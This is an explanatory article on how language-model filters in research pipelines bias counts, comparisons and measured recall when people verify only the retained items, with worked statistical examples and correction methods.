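# Language models as unchecked filters in research: how they bias results when people verify only a sample

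## What a model filter is and which of its errors people see

A model filter is a step in a study where researchers use a language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to select items for analysis or sort them into groups. The items can be abstracts from a literature search, interview transcripts, chat logs, public comments or test questions. Keyword searches and trained classifiers have done this for years, but with a language model, a researcher can write the criterion in ordinary language and have a thousand abstracts sorted in about an hour. People then check some of the decisions, mostly on items the filter kept. A filter can keep an item it should have dropped or drop one it should have kept, and a person who reads only the kept items won't see those that were wrongly dropped.

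### From collection to analysis

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) documents such a pipeline in unusual detail. The paper reviews research on language models that judge whether software behaves correctly. Database searches returned 2,245 distinct records, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared each title and abstract with written criteria and answered include, maybe or exclude. Mughal and Bilal kept the maybes along with the includes, which gave 178 retained items and 2,067 discarded items. Two people then screened all the retained items and a random tenth of the discarded ones (207 records) without seeing the model's answers. They judged 115 of these records worth reading in full, and 54 remained after the full reading.

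Other pipelines follow the same order of collection, model judgement, partial human check and analysis, but no human reads the discards. For *MoveBench* (2026), a set of test questions about sports and health coaching, a model rates each machine-written question and automatically rejects those with a moderate or high risk of a flaw. Experts review the rest. *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about satellite and aerial images, started with more than 6,500 generated questions, which automated checks cut to 2,694. Nine specialists read all 2,694 and rejected 694 more, but they did not read the 3,800 or so questions that the automated checks had removed.

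Volume is the usual reason for filtering this way. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a lawsuit in which the defendants gathered the equivalent of eighty million pages. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations between users and Claude. Nobody is going to read collections of that size in full. The case is weaker for smaller collections. Mughal and Bilal say their corpus of 2,245 records was too large to screen every record twice by hand. But a reviewer in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) screened 1,131 abstracts in 1,176 minutes. At that pace, one person could screen 2,245 records in about 39 hours, so double screening would have taken two people roughly a working week each, which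 is substantial but feasible.

Human screeners also overlook relevant items, even when they read everything by hand. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes human mistakes that could have left a review without some of its evidence if the models had not flagged the studies.

### What the model's judgement decides

In the pipelines above, the model keeps or drops items, but it can also sort them into the groups that a study compares. Sharma and colleagues used models for both tasks when they looked for conversations in which an AI assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations from none to severe on several scales, and the researchers compared the resulting groups.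 They found, for instance, that conversations with more severe signs of user vulnerability also had higher rates of potential distortion. A rating error leaves a conversation in the data but can put it in the wrong group, which affects both groups in the comparison. If the model rates a severe conversation as mild, that conversation is missing from the severe group and wrongly included in the mild one.

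In a third arrangement, the model scores each item, and only items that pass a threshold count. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that stages conversations meant to draw out a particular behaviour from an AI model, such as favouring itself when it should be neutral. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and the headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The paper also uses this kind of cutoff to exclude transcripts. Removing those that scored 7 or more for being unrealistic, or for signs that the tested model had recognised a test, slightly raised the measured rate of self-preference.

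The threshold determines which error becomes common. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page from a maker of legal-review software, explains that a high cutoff generally raises the share of kept items that are relevant and lowers the share of relevant items that are kept. *DelusionEval* (2026), a measure of chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, converts scores from 0 to 10 into yes or no using cutoffs that earlier work chose to make the "yes" answers as reliable as possible. That choice is defensible for someone who wants few false alarms, but it doesn't limit how many real instances score below the cutoff.

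### The four outcomes

A relevant item is one that truly meets the study's criterion, however the filter classified it. In practice, researchers check the filter against a reference label, a human judgement they treat as correct. That judgement can be only a rough guide to true relevance. In Mughal and Bilal's review, the reference was the two screeners' consensus on titles and abstracts, and more than half of the records that consensus favoured later failed full-text screening.

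Suppose a study collects 10,000 items, 500 of them relevant, and applies a filter that keeps 80% of the relevant items and throws out 95% of the irrelevant ones. Every item then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is relevant and whether the filter keeps it.

| | Retained | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Irrelevant | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

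The usual measures of a filter are all fractions of these numbers, and most confusion about them comes from forgetting which number is the denominator.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items, before filtering, that are relevant | 500 of 10,000, or 5% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | share of all relevant items that the filter retains | 400 of 500, or 80% |
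| Specificity | share of all irrelevant items that the filter discards | 9,025 of 9,500, or 95% |
| Precision | share of retained items that are relevant | 400 of 875, or 46% |
| False omission rate (elusion, in legal document review) | share of discarded items that are relevant | 100 of 9,125, or 1.1% |
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that are correct | 9,425 of 10,000, or 94% |
| Youden's J | recall plus specificity minus one | 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75 |

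Accuracy is the least informative of these when relevant items are rare. A filter that discarded all 10,000 items would be right 95% of the time, slightly better than the one in the example, and would leave nothing to study. Figalová and colleagues warn of the same problem with agreement between screeners, where many shared exclusions can hide disagreement over the few records that matter. Recall alone is also easy to maximize, because a filter that keeps everything has perfect recall. Youden's J is 0 for a filter that discards everything or keeps everything, and it reaches 1 only when a filter makes no errors.

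The false omission rate needs even more care. Here it is only 1.1%, but the 100 relevant items the filter discarded are a fifth of all the relevant items. The rate is low mainly because the filter discarded many items and few items in the whole set were relevant. Discarding items at random would give a rate of only 5%.

A filter's reported recall also depends on which outcome the paper treats as the one to find. *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing document search, uses two model filters to remove bad test questions. Eight researchers checked 480 of the filters' decisions, half of them passes and half fails. *RARE* reports recall of 89.6% for the first filter and 83.6% for the second, but this is recall of *flawed* questions, because the paper treats "fail" as the outcome to find. Of the 120 rejected questions checked for each filter, people judged 51 to be sound for the first and 59 for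 the second. If the sound questions are the relevant items, those are false omission rates of 43% and 49%. *RARE* argues that keeping a flawed question harms a test more than losing a sound one. This seems right where questions are easy to generate, provided that the lost questions are no harder or easier than the surviving ones.

Differential error is filter error whose rate differs between the groups or conditions being compared. If 500 relevant items are split evenly between two years, and the filter's recall is 90% for the first year and 70% for the second, its overall recall is 80%. But it keeps 225 relevant items from the first year and 175 from the second, so a reader would see a decline that didn't happen.

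### Why the two errors have different fates

Whoever reads the 875 retained items can throw out the 475 irrelevant ones, and at about a minute per item the reading takes about fifteen hours. Nobody rereads the discards, so the 100 relevant items among them are missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, note that keeping too much adds to the work of review but destroys no information, while no later stage can review, label or learn from an item it never receives. Better analysis or more careful reading of the retained items cannot recover the missing ones.

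People can still recover a lost item by going back to the discards, if the researchers saved them, or by searching in a way that avoids the filter. In literature reviews, one such way is citation searching, which means checking the reference lists of included papers and the later papers that cite them. Mughal and Bilal added 29 studies this way. Citation searching doesn't work for chat logs or survey comments, because they have no reference lists.

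### What each kind of check can reveal

The audit sample is the set of items whose filter decisions a person checks. Which of the filter's errors people see depends on where that sample comes from. The table shows what people would find on average in the running example if they had time to read 875 items, for different ways of choosing them.

| Items checked | Relevant, retained | Irrelevant, retained | Relevant, discarded | Irrelevant, discarded |
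|---|---|---|---|---|
| All retained items | 400 | 475 | 0 | 0 |
| Random sample of everything | 35 | 42 | 9 | 790 |
| Random sample of the discards | 0 | 0 | 10 | 865 |
| Low-confidence or disputed items | some | some | only those in doubt | only those in doubt |

Checking the retained items gives the filter's precision exactly but no information about the 100 lost items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no amount of labelling retained items can put a useful limit on the number lost. The same problem can arise when researchers use such a sample to choose a model. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) needed a judge model to spot when an AI under test says it suspects it is being tested. They compared candidate judges on 65 hand-labelled transcripts, all already flagged for such suspicion, so the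 comparison could not include remarks in unflagged transcripts.

A random sample of everything contains all four outcomes in their natural proportions, so it can support an estimate of any measure in the list. But most of the reading goes to irrelevant discards, and recall in this example would rest on 44 relevant items. How authors report the result also matters. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a Gemini model to pick out relevant conference papers, and two annotators compared their own judgements with 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 decisions and the other on 113. This agreement measures accuracy, which does not separate papers wrongly dropped from papers wrongly kept. The sample also covered only papers that had reached the model. For one large conference, AAAI, a keyword search had already reduced 14,137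 papers to 1,022.

A discard audit, which checks a random sample of the discarded items, estimates the false omission rate directly. If 10 of 875 sampled discards are relevant, then about 100 of all 9,125 discards probably are. To calculate recall, people also need to know how many of the retained items are relevant, and lawyers have run into trouble by assuming it. Douglas Forrest, an e-discovery executive who has advised plaintiffs on such matters, discusses an example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. In a regulatory case, a sample of the documents that a review program had discarded contained nothing relevant, and the program reported 100% recall. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection estimated recall at 64%. Hired reviewers had earlier marked relevant documents as irrelevant, so those documents were not among the discards that the audit sampled.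 The program was an older kind of classifier, not a language model, but the same problem can occur in any pipeline where items can drop out at more than one point.

Checking only low-confidence or disputed items directs people's time to where the model seems likely to be wrong, but it misses errors the model makes consistently. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI companions for family caregivers, has a judge model score the same safety question five times and treats scattered answers as a sign that a person should check. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice over the same 1,131 abstracts with identical instructions. The two runs disagreed on 94 records, 29 of which turned out to be eligible for the review, so a person checking the disagreements could have recovered all 29. That person would not have seen another 40 eligible records, because both runs had rejected them.

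Many studies mix these checks, reading all of the retained items and a small share of the discards. This is partial verification, which means checking items at rates that depend on whether the filter kept them. It distorts measured recall unless researchers reweight the sample. In the running example, people who read all 875 retained items and a tenth of the discards would find 400 relevant items among the retained and about 10 among the sampled discards. Recall among the checked items is 400 of 410, or 98%. But each sampled discard represents ten, so the discards contain about 100 relevant items, and the corrected recall is about 400 of 500, or 80%.

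Mughal and Bilal's figures show the same effect. They report 99.1% recall on the records that people checked, because the model kept 114 of the 115 that the screeners wanted. The one miss turned up in a one-in-ten sample of the discards, and they project about nine more among the 1,860 discards that nobody read, which would lower recall to about 92%. Their interval for the unread misses runs from roughly 0 to 50, and at 50 recall would be 69%.

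## Theory: how filter errors change a count, a comparison and a measured accuracy

### The retained share

The simplest use of a filter is to count something, such as the share of public comments that oppose a new rule. The retained items come from two sources. Some are relevant, and they make up prevalence × recall of the whole collection. The others are irrelevant items that got through by mistake, and they make up (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). Adding the two gives the retained share, p:

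p = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

In the running example of 10,000 items, p is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.75%. The true prevalence is 5%, so a researcher who used the retained share as the estimate would overstate prevalence by three quarters. If people then read the retained items and throw out the irrelevant ones, the second term drops to zero and the estimate falls to 4%, which understates prevalence by one fifth.

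Removing wrongly retained items can also make a count less accurate. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* that the two errors cancel when prevalence equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − recall − specificity). For the filter in the running example, that happens at 20%. With 2,000 relevant items among the 10,000, it would lose 400 of them and wrongly keep 400 others, so the count would be correct even though a fifth of the retained items were irrelevant. If people then removed those 400, the count would fall to 1,600.

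Grouping the prevalence terms gives p = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × J, where J is Youden's J, 0.75 for the filter in the running example. That filter would retain 5% of a collection that contained nothing relevant, and each additional percentage point of prevalence would add 0.75 points to the retained share. The Rogan-Gladen estimator solves this equation for prevalence, but it requires both recall and specificity, and partial checks measure recall least well.

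### Comparing two groups

Many researchers care less about a count than about whether it differs between groups. Suppose 6% of the items in one group and 3% in another are relevant, and the filter from the running example works equally well on both.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 6% | 3% | 2.0 | 3 points |
| Retained share | 9.5% | 7.25% | 1.3 | 2.25 points |
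| Share left after people remove irrelevant items | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.0 | 2.4 points |

The false positives hide most of the contrast between the groups because the two groups contain nearly equal numbers of them. Once people have removed them, the ratio is correct and the difference is 80% of its true size. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) shows the same pattern for clinical trials that class each patient as improved or not. With no false positives and equal recall in both arms, the ratio is unbiased at any level of recall, while the difference shrinks in proportion to recall. So a study that only needs a ratio can use a filter that loses many items, as long as it loses the same share from each group.

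Filter error is random when every relevant item has the same chance of being lost and every irrelevant item has the same chance of getting through. It is differential when those chances vary between the groups being compared, and it can then produce a difference where none exists. In the earlier example of two years with 250 relevant items each, recall of 90% and 70% left 225 and 175 of them. Suppose the items are public comments, 5,000 a year, so the true rate is 5% in both years. If people read everything the filter kept and remove whatever is irrelevant, the verified rates are 4.5% and 3.5%. A standard test for the difference gives a p-value of about 0.01, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

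Rereading the 400 comments wouldn't help, since they are all relevant. Collecting 50,000 comments a year would make things worse, because the interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.2 points and look like very strong evidence for a decline that never happened. The filter's accuracy would also be little help in detecting the error. With a specificity of 95% in both years, accuracy would fall only from 94.75% in the first year to 93.75% in the second.

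A less accurate model can therefore do less harm. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the rate of adverse reactions, with a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds scale. An annotator that flipped 15% of labels at random gave an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was about 94% accurate, but it missed 25% of the reactions among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the others. Its estimate was 0.37, which makes the drug look much safer than it is. A third, just as accurate as the second, missed 3% of reactions among patients on the drug and 30% among the others, and gave an estimate of 1.43.

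Random error usually pulls a comparison towards zero, but differential error can exaggerate it. Researchers sometimes treat a positive finding as safe because they expect the true effect to be larger, if anything, but that reasoning doesn't hold when the error is differential. In simulations for *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the bias in an uncorrected estimate went from negative to positive as errors in the outcome label became more systematic.

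How much this matters depends on the gap in recall and the size of the effect. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated infection tests that had no false positives. When recall was 97.5% among vaccinated people and 92.5% among unvaccinated people, the median odds ratio was 9% too high, and when the two figures were swapped, it was 4% too low. An error of this size would hardly change the conclusion about a vaccine that prevents most infections, but it could easily be larger than an effect of a few percent. False positives in just 1% of uninfected people caused a larger error, raising the odds ratio by 8% to 38%. Reading all the retained items removes false positives, which is a good argument for the usual check.

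Goldstein and colleagues recommend assuming that recall differs across groups until someone shows that it is equal. They argue that validation samples are normally too small to establish equality, and that differential error can arise by chance or from splitting a continuous quantity into yes and no. A filter with a score threshold splits its scores in this way.

### When the lost items are unlike the rest

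A filter can also bias an average. Suppose a review averages the benefit of a treatment over 100 relevant studies, and the filter is better at recognising abstracts that state a clear result. It keeps 80 studies with an average effect of 0.40 and loses 20 with an average of 0.15. The true average is 0.35, so the review overstates the benefit by 0.05. In general, the error is the share of relevant items lost (here 0.20) multiplied by the difference between the averages of the retained and lost items (here 0.25). The same arithmetic applies to the average sentiment of comments, severity of incidents or difficulty of test questions.

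*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) measured such a gap in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. A 7-billion-parameter language model labelled each posting as remote or not, so that the study could estimate how much more remote jobs pay. About 95% of the postings it labelled remote were remote according to their text, so it would easily have passed a check of its positive labels. But it missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote. The model tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once in the middle. Long postings were for better-paid jobs. Among broadly similar jobs, the remote postings it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught.

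With the employers' own labels, remote jobs paid about 16% more. With the model's labels the figure was 9%. Farahat then altered the model's labels to see which errors were responsible:

| Labels used | Estimated pay gap (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Employer's own | 0.150 |
| Model's | 0.086 |
| Model's, with false positives corrected | 0.077 |
| Model's, with misses corrected | 0.153 |
| Model's, with the same number of misses chosen at random | 0.128 |

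Correcting the false positives, which is roughly what people do when they check only the positive labels, moved the estimate slightly further from the truth. Making the misses random removed about two thirds of the bias, so most of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

This evidence is limited to one data set and one small model. The missed postings also stayed in the analysis as supposed on-site jobs, whereas a filter that discards items would have removed them. The employers' labels were imperfect too. Of the apparent false positives, 86% were remote according to the text of the posting, so careful human readers would have kept most of them classified as remote.

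Farahat also works out when misses should matter more than false positives. When only 3% of items belong to the group of interest and the model misses half of them, random misses have to outnumber false positives by about 33 to 1 to do as much damage. But a ratio of 1.4 to 1 is enough if the outcome is higher for the missed items than for the caught ones by half of the effect under study. The older advice to worry mainly about false positives when the target is rare holds only if the misses are close to random. With a language model they may not be, because the text it reads to decide often also describes the outcome or something related to it.

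A model also selects items when it declines to answer some of them. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names and compared its answers with what the voters had reported. Haiku was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, better than any of the other tools, but it labelled only half of the voters. Haiku led because it answered the easy cases. On those same voters an older classifier, pyethnicity, was right 90.0% of the time, and on the half it was most confident about it reached 94.1%. Haiku disproportionately left older Black voters unlabelled, which made Black voters look younger than they were. The true age gap between White and Black voters was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years. Filling in the missing labels with a tool that labels everyone removed the part of this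 error that came from selection, but not the part that came from voters whom Haiku had put in the wrong group.

Researchers sometimes make such a selection deliberately. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, started with 2,665 questions and published the 1,696 that at least one of seven models had answered wrongly. A model that was not used in the selection scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the published one, which implies about 95% on the dropped questions. The published set may still be fine for ranking models, since this model scored close to the average of the seven on both sets. But the 59% is a poor measure of how much the model knows about Taiwan in general.

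### How a filter creates a correlation

Selection can also make two unrelated features look related. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* uses a standard example, a university that admits students for high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. An admitted student who is weak at sport must be academically strong, so the two abilities are negatively correlated among admitted students even if they are independent among applicants.

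A much less strict filter can also have this effect. Suppose the 500 relevant items in the running example are complaints. Half are explicit and half are severe, and the two features are independent, so each of the four combinations contains 125 complaints. Either feature makes a complaint easier to recognise.

| | Relevant items | Retained items |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and severe | 125 | 120 |
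| Explicit, not severe | 125 | 115 |
| Severe, not explicit | 125 | 115 |
| Neither | 125 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 400 |

Before filtering, half of the explicit complaints and half of the others are severe. After filtering, 120 of the 235 remaining explicit complaints (51%) are severe, compared with 115 of the 165 others (70%). A researcher would conclude that people with severe complaints tend to express them indirectly. The correlation between explicitness and severity is −0.19, which is highly significant with 400 items. Overall recall is still a respectable 80%.

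The false correlation appears when one feature can make up for the lack of the other. Filters seem naturally to behave this way, since one strong cue is often enough for an item to pass. But if explicit complaints were, say, 1.5 times as likely to get through as implicit ones, whether or not they were severe, the two features would stay independent among the retained items.

Even a very small distortion can look convincing in a large sample. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) simulated a health study in which two traits affected who took part, and a genetic score linked to the first trait had no association with the second. They ran the simulation 100 times, each with about half a million participants out of nine million people. When the traits had fairly strong effects on participation and the score had a correlation of 0.2 with the first trait, the 95% interval excluded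 the true value of zero every time, even though the false association averaged only −0.006 standard deviations. When the effects on participation were weak, at least 89 of the 100 intervals included zero.

They also give a real example from a British birth cohort, where a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to mothers' education, with an odds ratio of 1.01. In a sub-study that included only families with complete DNA samples, the odds ratio was 1.20. The interval around 1.20 only just excludes 1, so chance remains a possible explanation.

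A similar pattern has turned up in language data. Earlier work used sentence pairs selected because people disagreed about whether one sentence follows from the other. In those pairs, certain logical operators predicted how much people disagreed. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) found no such relationship in pairs that had not been selected for disagreement. The earlier pairs were selected using human labels, but a model that keeps only the doubtful items would impose the same kind of selection.

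### When lost items cost only sample size

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that random exclusions mainly make estimates less certain, while non-random ones can bias them. If the filter in the running example, which has 80% recall, loses 100 of the 500 relevant items at random, then averages, proportions and correlations among the remaining 400 are still right on average. Their standard errors are about 12% larger, because they grow by a factor of √(500/400). The count is still too low, but by a known factor if someone has measured recall.

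A filter can lose documents non-randomly without biasing an average. For example, missing badly formatted documents does no harm if formatting is unrelated to the quantity being averaged. The loss causes bias when the lost items differ from the kept ones on the variables in the analysis, and people can only find out whether they do by reading some of the lost items.

### Measured recall when people check mostly what the filter kept

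Partial verification also affects the filter's measured accuracy, a problem medical researchers have studied for decades as verification bias. Doctors usually follow up a positive screening test with a definitive one, such as a biopsy, but rarely do so after a negative result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan is normal for the other 400, and 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

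Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (recall) of 91%. But the biopsies covered three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 scales each group back up to its full size. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have it. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so about 50 of the 400 people with normal scans have it. The scan therefore detects 67 of about 117 cancers. The correction lowers sensitivity from 91% to 57% and raises specificity from 58% to 91%, so the scan misses more cancers and raises fewer false alarms than the uncorrected figures imply.

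Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from the late 1970s, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors hadn't recognised. It also cites a later review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

For a model filter, the corrected recall is

recall = (retained items × precision) / (retained items × precision + discarded items × false omission rate)

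with precision and the false omission rate taken from the checked items. Suppose people check all 875 retained items in the running example but only 200 of the 9,125 discarded ones, and find 2 relevant items among those 200.

| | Retained | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the collection | 875 | 9,125 |
| Items checked | 875 | 200 |
| Relevant among those checked | 400 | 2 |
| Items that each checked item represents | 1 | 45.6 |
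| Estimated relevant items | 400 | 91 |

Recall among the checked items is 400 of 402, or 99.5%. After reweighting, it is 400 of 491, or about 81%, close to the true 80%. Raw specificity, by contrast, is too low. The filter had discarded 198 of the 673 irrelevant items that people checked, or 29%, while the reweighted figure is 95%.

The corrected recall depends heavily on those 2 items. If the sample had contained 1 relevant item, the estimate would have been 90%; with 3 it would have been 75%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% based on no missed cases among the women checked. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. Reweighting removes the bias on average, but any one estimate also needs a confidence limit on the number of missed items.

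### What the reweighting assumes

Precision and the false omission rate need no correction in this example, even though people checked the retained items far more often than the discards. Each measure uses only one side of the filter's decision. If the checked discards are a random sample of all discards, the relevant share will be the same in both, apart from chance, so checking fewer of them makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Recall combines the two sides, so it is biased when one side is over-represented among the checked items. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, illustrates this with a test whose true sensitivity is 80%. When doctors verify every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, the apparent sensitivity is 98%. The share of positive results that are correct is 47% whether or not everyone is verified.

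The correction assumes that, among items with the same filter decision, whether people check an item does not depend on its relevance. Statisticians call this missing at random. Checking a random sample of the discards guarantees it. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if other information affects the choice, the predictive values are also biased. For a filter, these are precision and the false omission rate.

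A heart study that Alonzo reanalyses shows how much can depend on this. Of 487 patients with chest pain who had a stress test, 78 then had the definitive examination, including 50 of the 80 with a positive result but only 28 of the 407 with a negative one. The raw sensitivity was 74%, and the corrected figure is 24%. But 15 of the 28 examined patients with a negative result had heart disease, and doctors had probably chosen the patients they were most worried about. If so, the disease was less common among the other 379, and 24% is too low. Without any assumption about the unexamined patients, the data allow a sensitivity anywhere from 10% to 83%.

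The same thing can happen when people check the discards that look doubtful. Suppose they read the 200 discards on which the filter was least confident and find 20 relevant items. If they treated those 200 as a random sample, they would estimate 912 missed items and a recall of 30%, when the filter missed 100 and has a recall of 80%.

Doubtful items are still worth checking first because this recovers lost ones with little effort. Weighting each checked item by the inverse of its chance of being chosen corrects the estimate. The 200 doubtful discards were certain to be read, so the 20 relevant ones among them count once each. If people also draw 200 at random from the other 8,925 discards and find 2 relevant items, each of those stands for about 45. That gives 20 + 89 = 109 missed items and a recall of 79%. The method works only if every discarded item had some chance of being read, because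 weighting can't account for items that were excluded from the draw.

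## What a checked sample can prove about discarded items

Researchers who report an estimated recall of 81% based on 2 misses among 200 checked discards should also report a lower limit, which is a recall that the filter very probably reaches even if the sample contained unusually few misses by chance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work out how to calculate such limits and how much checking they require.

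### Why labels on retained items set no limit

Suppose people have read all 875 retained items and found 400 relevant ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari compare two cases that fit this result. In the first, 100 of the 9,125 discarded items are relevant, so recall is 80%. In the second, all 9,125 are relevant, so recall is 4% (400 of 9,525). The filter's decisions and the labels on the retained items are the same in both cases, so any procedure that uses only this information must give the same upper limit on the number of misses. If that limit has to be correct at least 95% of the time whatever the truth is, it has to be correct that often in the second case, where any limit below 9,125 is wrong. So at least 95% of the time, the procedure can only report that the filter missed no more items than it discarded.

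The second world is implausible, and looking at a few dozen discards would rule it out, but doing so is already an informal audit of the discards. Researchers who rule it out because they trust the model are making an assumption. That assumption may be reasonable, but the labels on the retained items are not evidence for it, however many there are.

### The least checking that any audit needs

A similar argument sets a lower limit on how many discards people must check to show that fewer than m of N are relevant. Assume their check always passes a perfect filter, one that loses no relevant items. Now suppose that m discards, chosen at random, are relevant. If people check T discards, the chance that they find any of these m is at most mT/N. If they find none, they see exactly what they would have seen with the perfect filter, so they wrongly conclude that fewer than m are relevant. To keep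 the chance of this error to 5% or less, mT/N must be at least 0.95, so they must check at least 0.95N/m discards.

Testing a perfect filter takes at least (1 − α − β) × N/m checks on average, where α is the accepted risk of passing a filter that wrongly discarded m or more items and β is the accepted risk of failing a perfect one. This bound holds even if people also read every retained item and use what they have seen so far to choose which discard to check next. A simple random sample needs at most about ln(1/α) × N/m checks, or 3N/m at 95% confidence. At that confidence level, a better way of choosing discards could therefore save at most about two thirds of the checks.

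The number of checks needed depends on the ratio of discards to misses (N/m), so a larger collection doesn't always need more. Ruling out 1,000 misses among 100,000 discards takes about as many checks as ruling out 10,000 among a million. Ruling out only 1,000 among a million takes ten times as many.

### Limits when the sample contains no misses

If a share q of the discards is relevant, the chance that n randomly chosen discards contain no relevant item is (1 − q)^n. The upper limit on the false omission rate is the value of q at which this chance falls to α. Solving (1 − q)^n = α gives

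q = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 checks find no wrongly discarded items, the false omission rate is probably below 1%.

The table converts this into recall for a filter that retained 400 relevant items and discarded 9,125 items.

| Discards checked, none relevant | Upper limit on the false omission rate | Most items missed | Lower limit on recall |
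|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 456 | 47% |
| 149 | 2% | 182 | 69% |
| 299 | 1% | 91 | 81% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 45 | 90% |
| 1,297 | 0.23% | 21 | 95% |

The formula assumes an unlimited number of discarded items. In a finite pile, each check leaves fewer items that could be misses. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this, which lowers the last figure from about 1,300 to 1,160. Showing that recall is at least 95% therefore takes roughly 1,200 checks without a single miss, or about an eighth of all the discards.

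A good filter may well fail this test. If it kept 400 relevant items and discarded 12, its recall is 97%, but the chance that 1,160 checks will find none of the 12 is only about one in five. Researchers who want a reasonable chance of showing 95% recall need either a nearly perfect filter or a sample large enough to allow for a few misses.

### Limits when the sample contains misses

The same principle applies when the sample contains misses. The upper limit is the highest false omission rate that would still have a reasonable chance of producing so few misses, and the lower limit is the lowest rate that would have a reasonable chance of producing so many. For 2 misses in 200 checks, the 95% interval runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, or between 11 and 325 missed items. Recall could therefore be from about 55% to 97%.

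Statisticians call these limits exact because they come from the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it. They contain the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level, though the range between them can be wider than necessary. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. For 2 misses in 200, it gives a range from −0.4% to 2.4%, and the upper end would put the lowest plausible recall at 65%, while the exact limit puts it at 55%.

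A bigger sample narrows the interval for recall, but slowly. If people checked 2,000 discards and found 22 relevant ones, the interval would still run from about 73% to 86%.

All these figures depend on people having read every retained item, so that the 400 is certain. If they haven't, they can draw one sample from the retained items and another from the discards. They then calculate the lower limit on recall from the fewest relevant items the filter could have kept and the most it could have lost. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a filter retains 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. People check 500 retained sentences and find 100 relevant, so the filter kept at least 4,983 relevant sentences. They also check 300 discarded sentences and find none relevant, so the filter lost at most 853. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85%. Each of the two limits has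 a 2.5% risk of being wrong, so the combined risk is at most 5%. If people had found one relevant sentence among the 300, the lower limit on recall would have been 79%, and if they had found two, it would have been 75%.

### Why a low false omission rate can hide poor recall

In the running example, a false omission rate of only 1.1% goes with the loss of a fifth of the relevant items. In general, the rate depends on recall and prevalence together:

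false omission rate = prevalence × (1 − recall) / share of items discarded

The table applies this to filters with a specificity of 95%.

| Prevalence | Rate if recall is 95% | Rate if recall is 80% | Rate if recall is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.21% | 0.53% |

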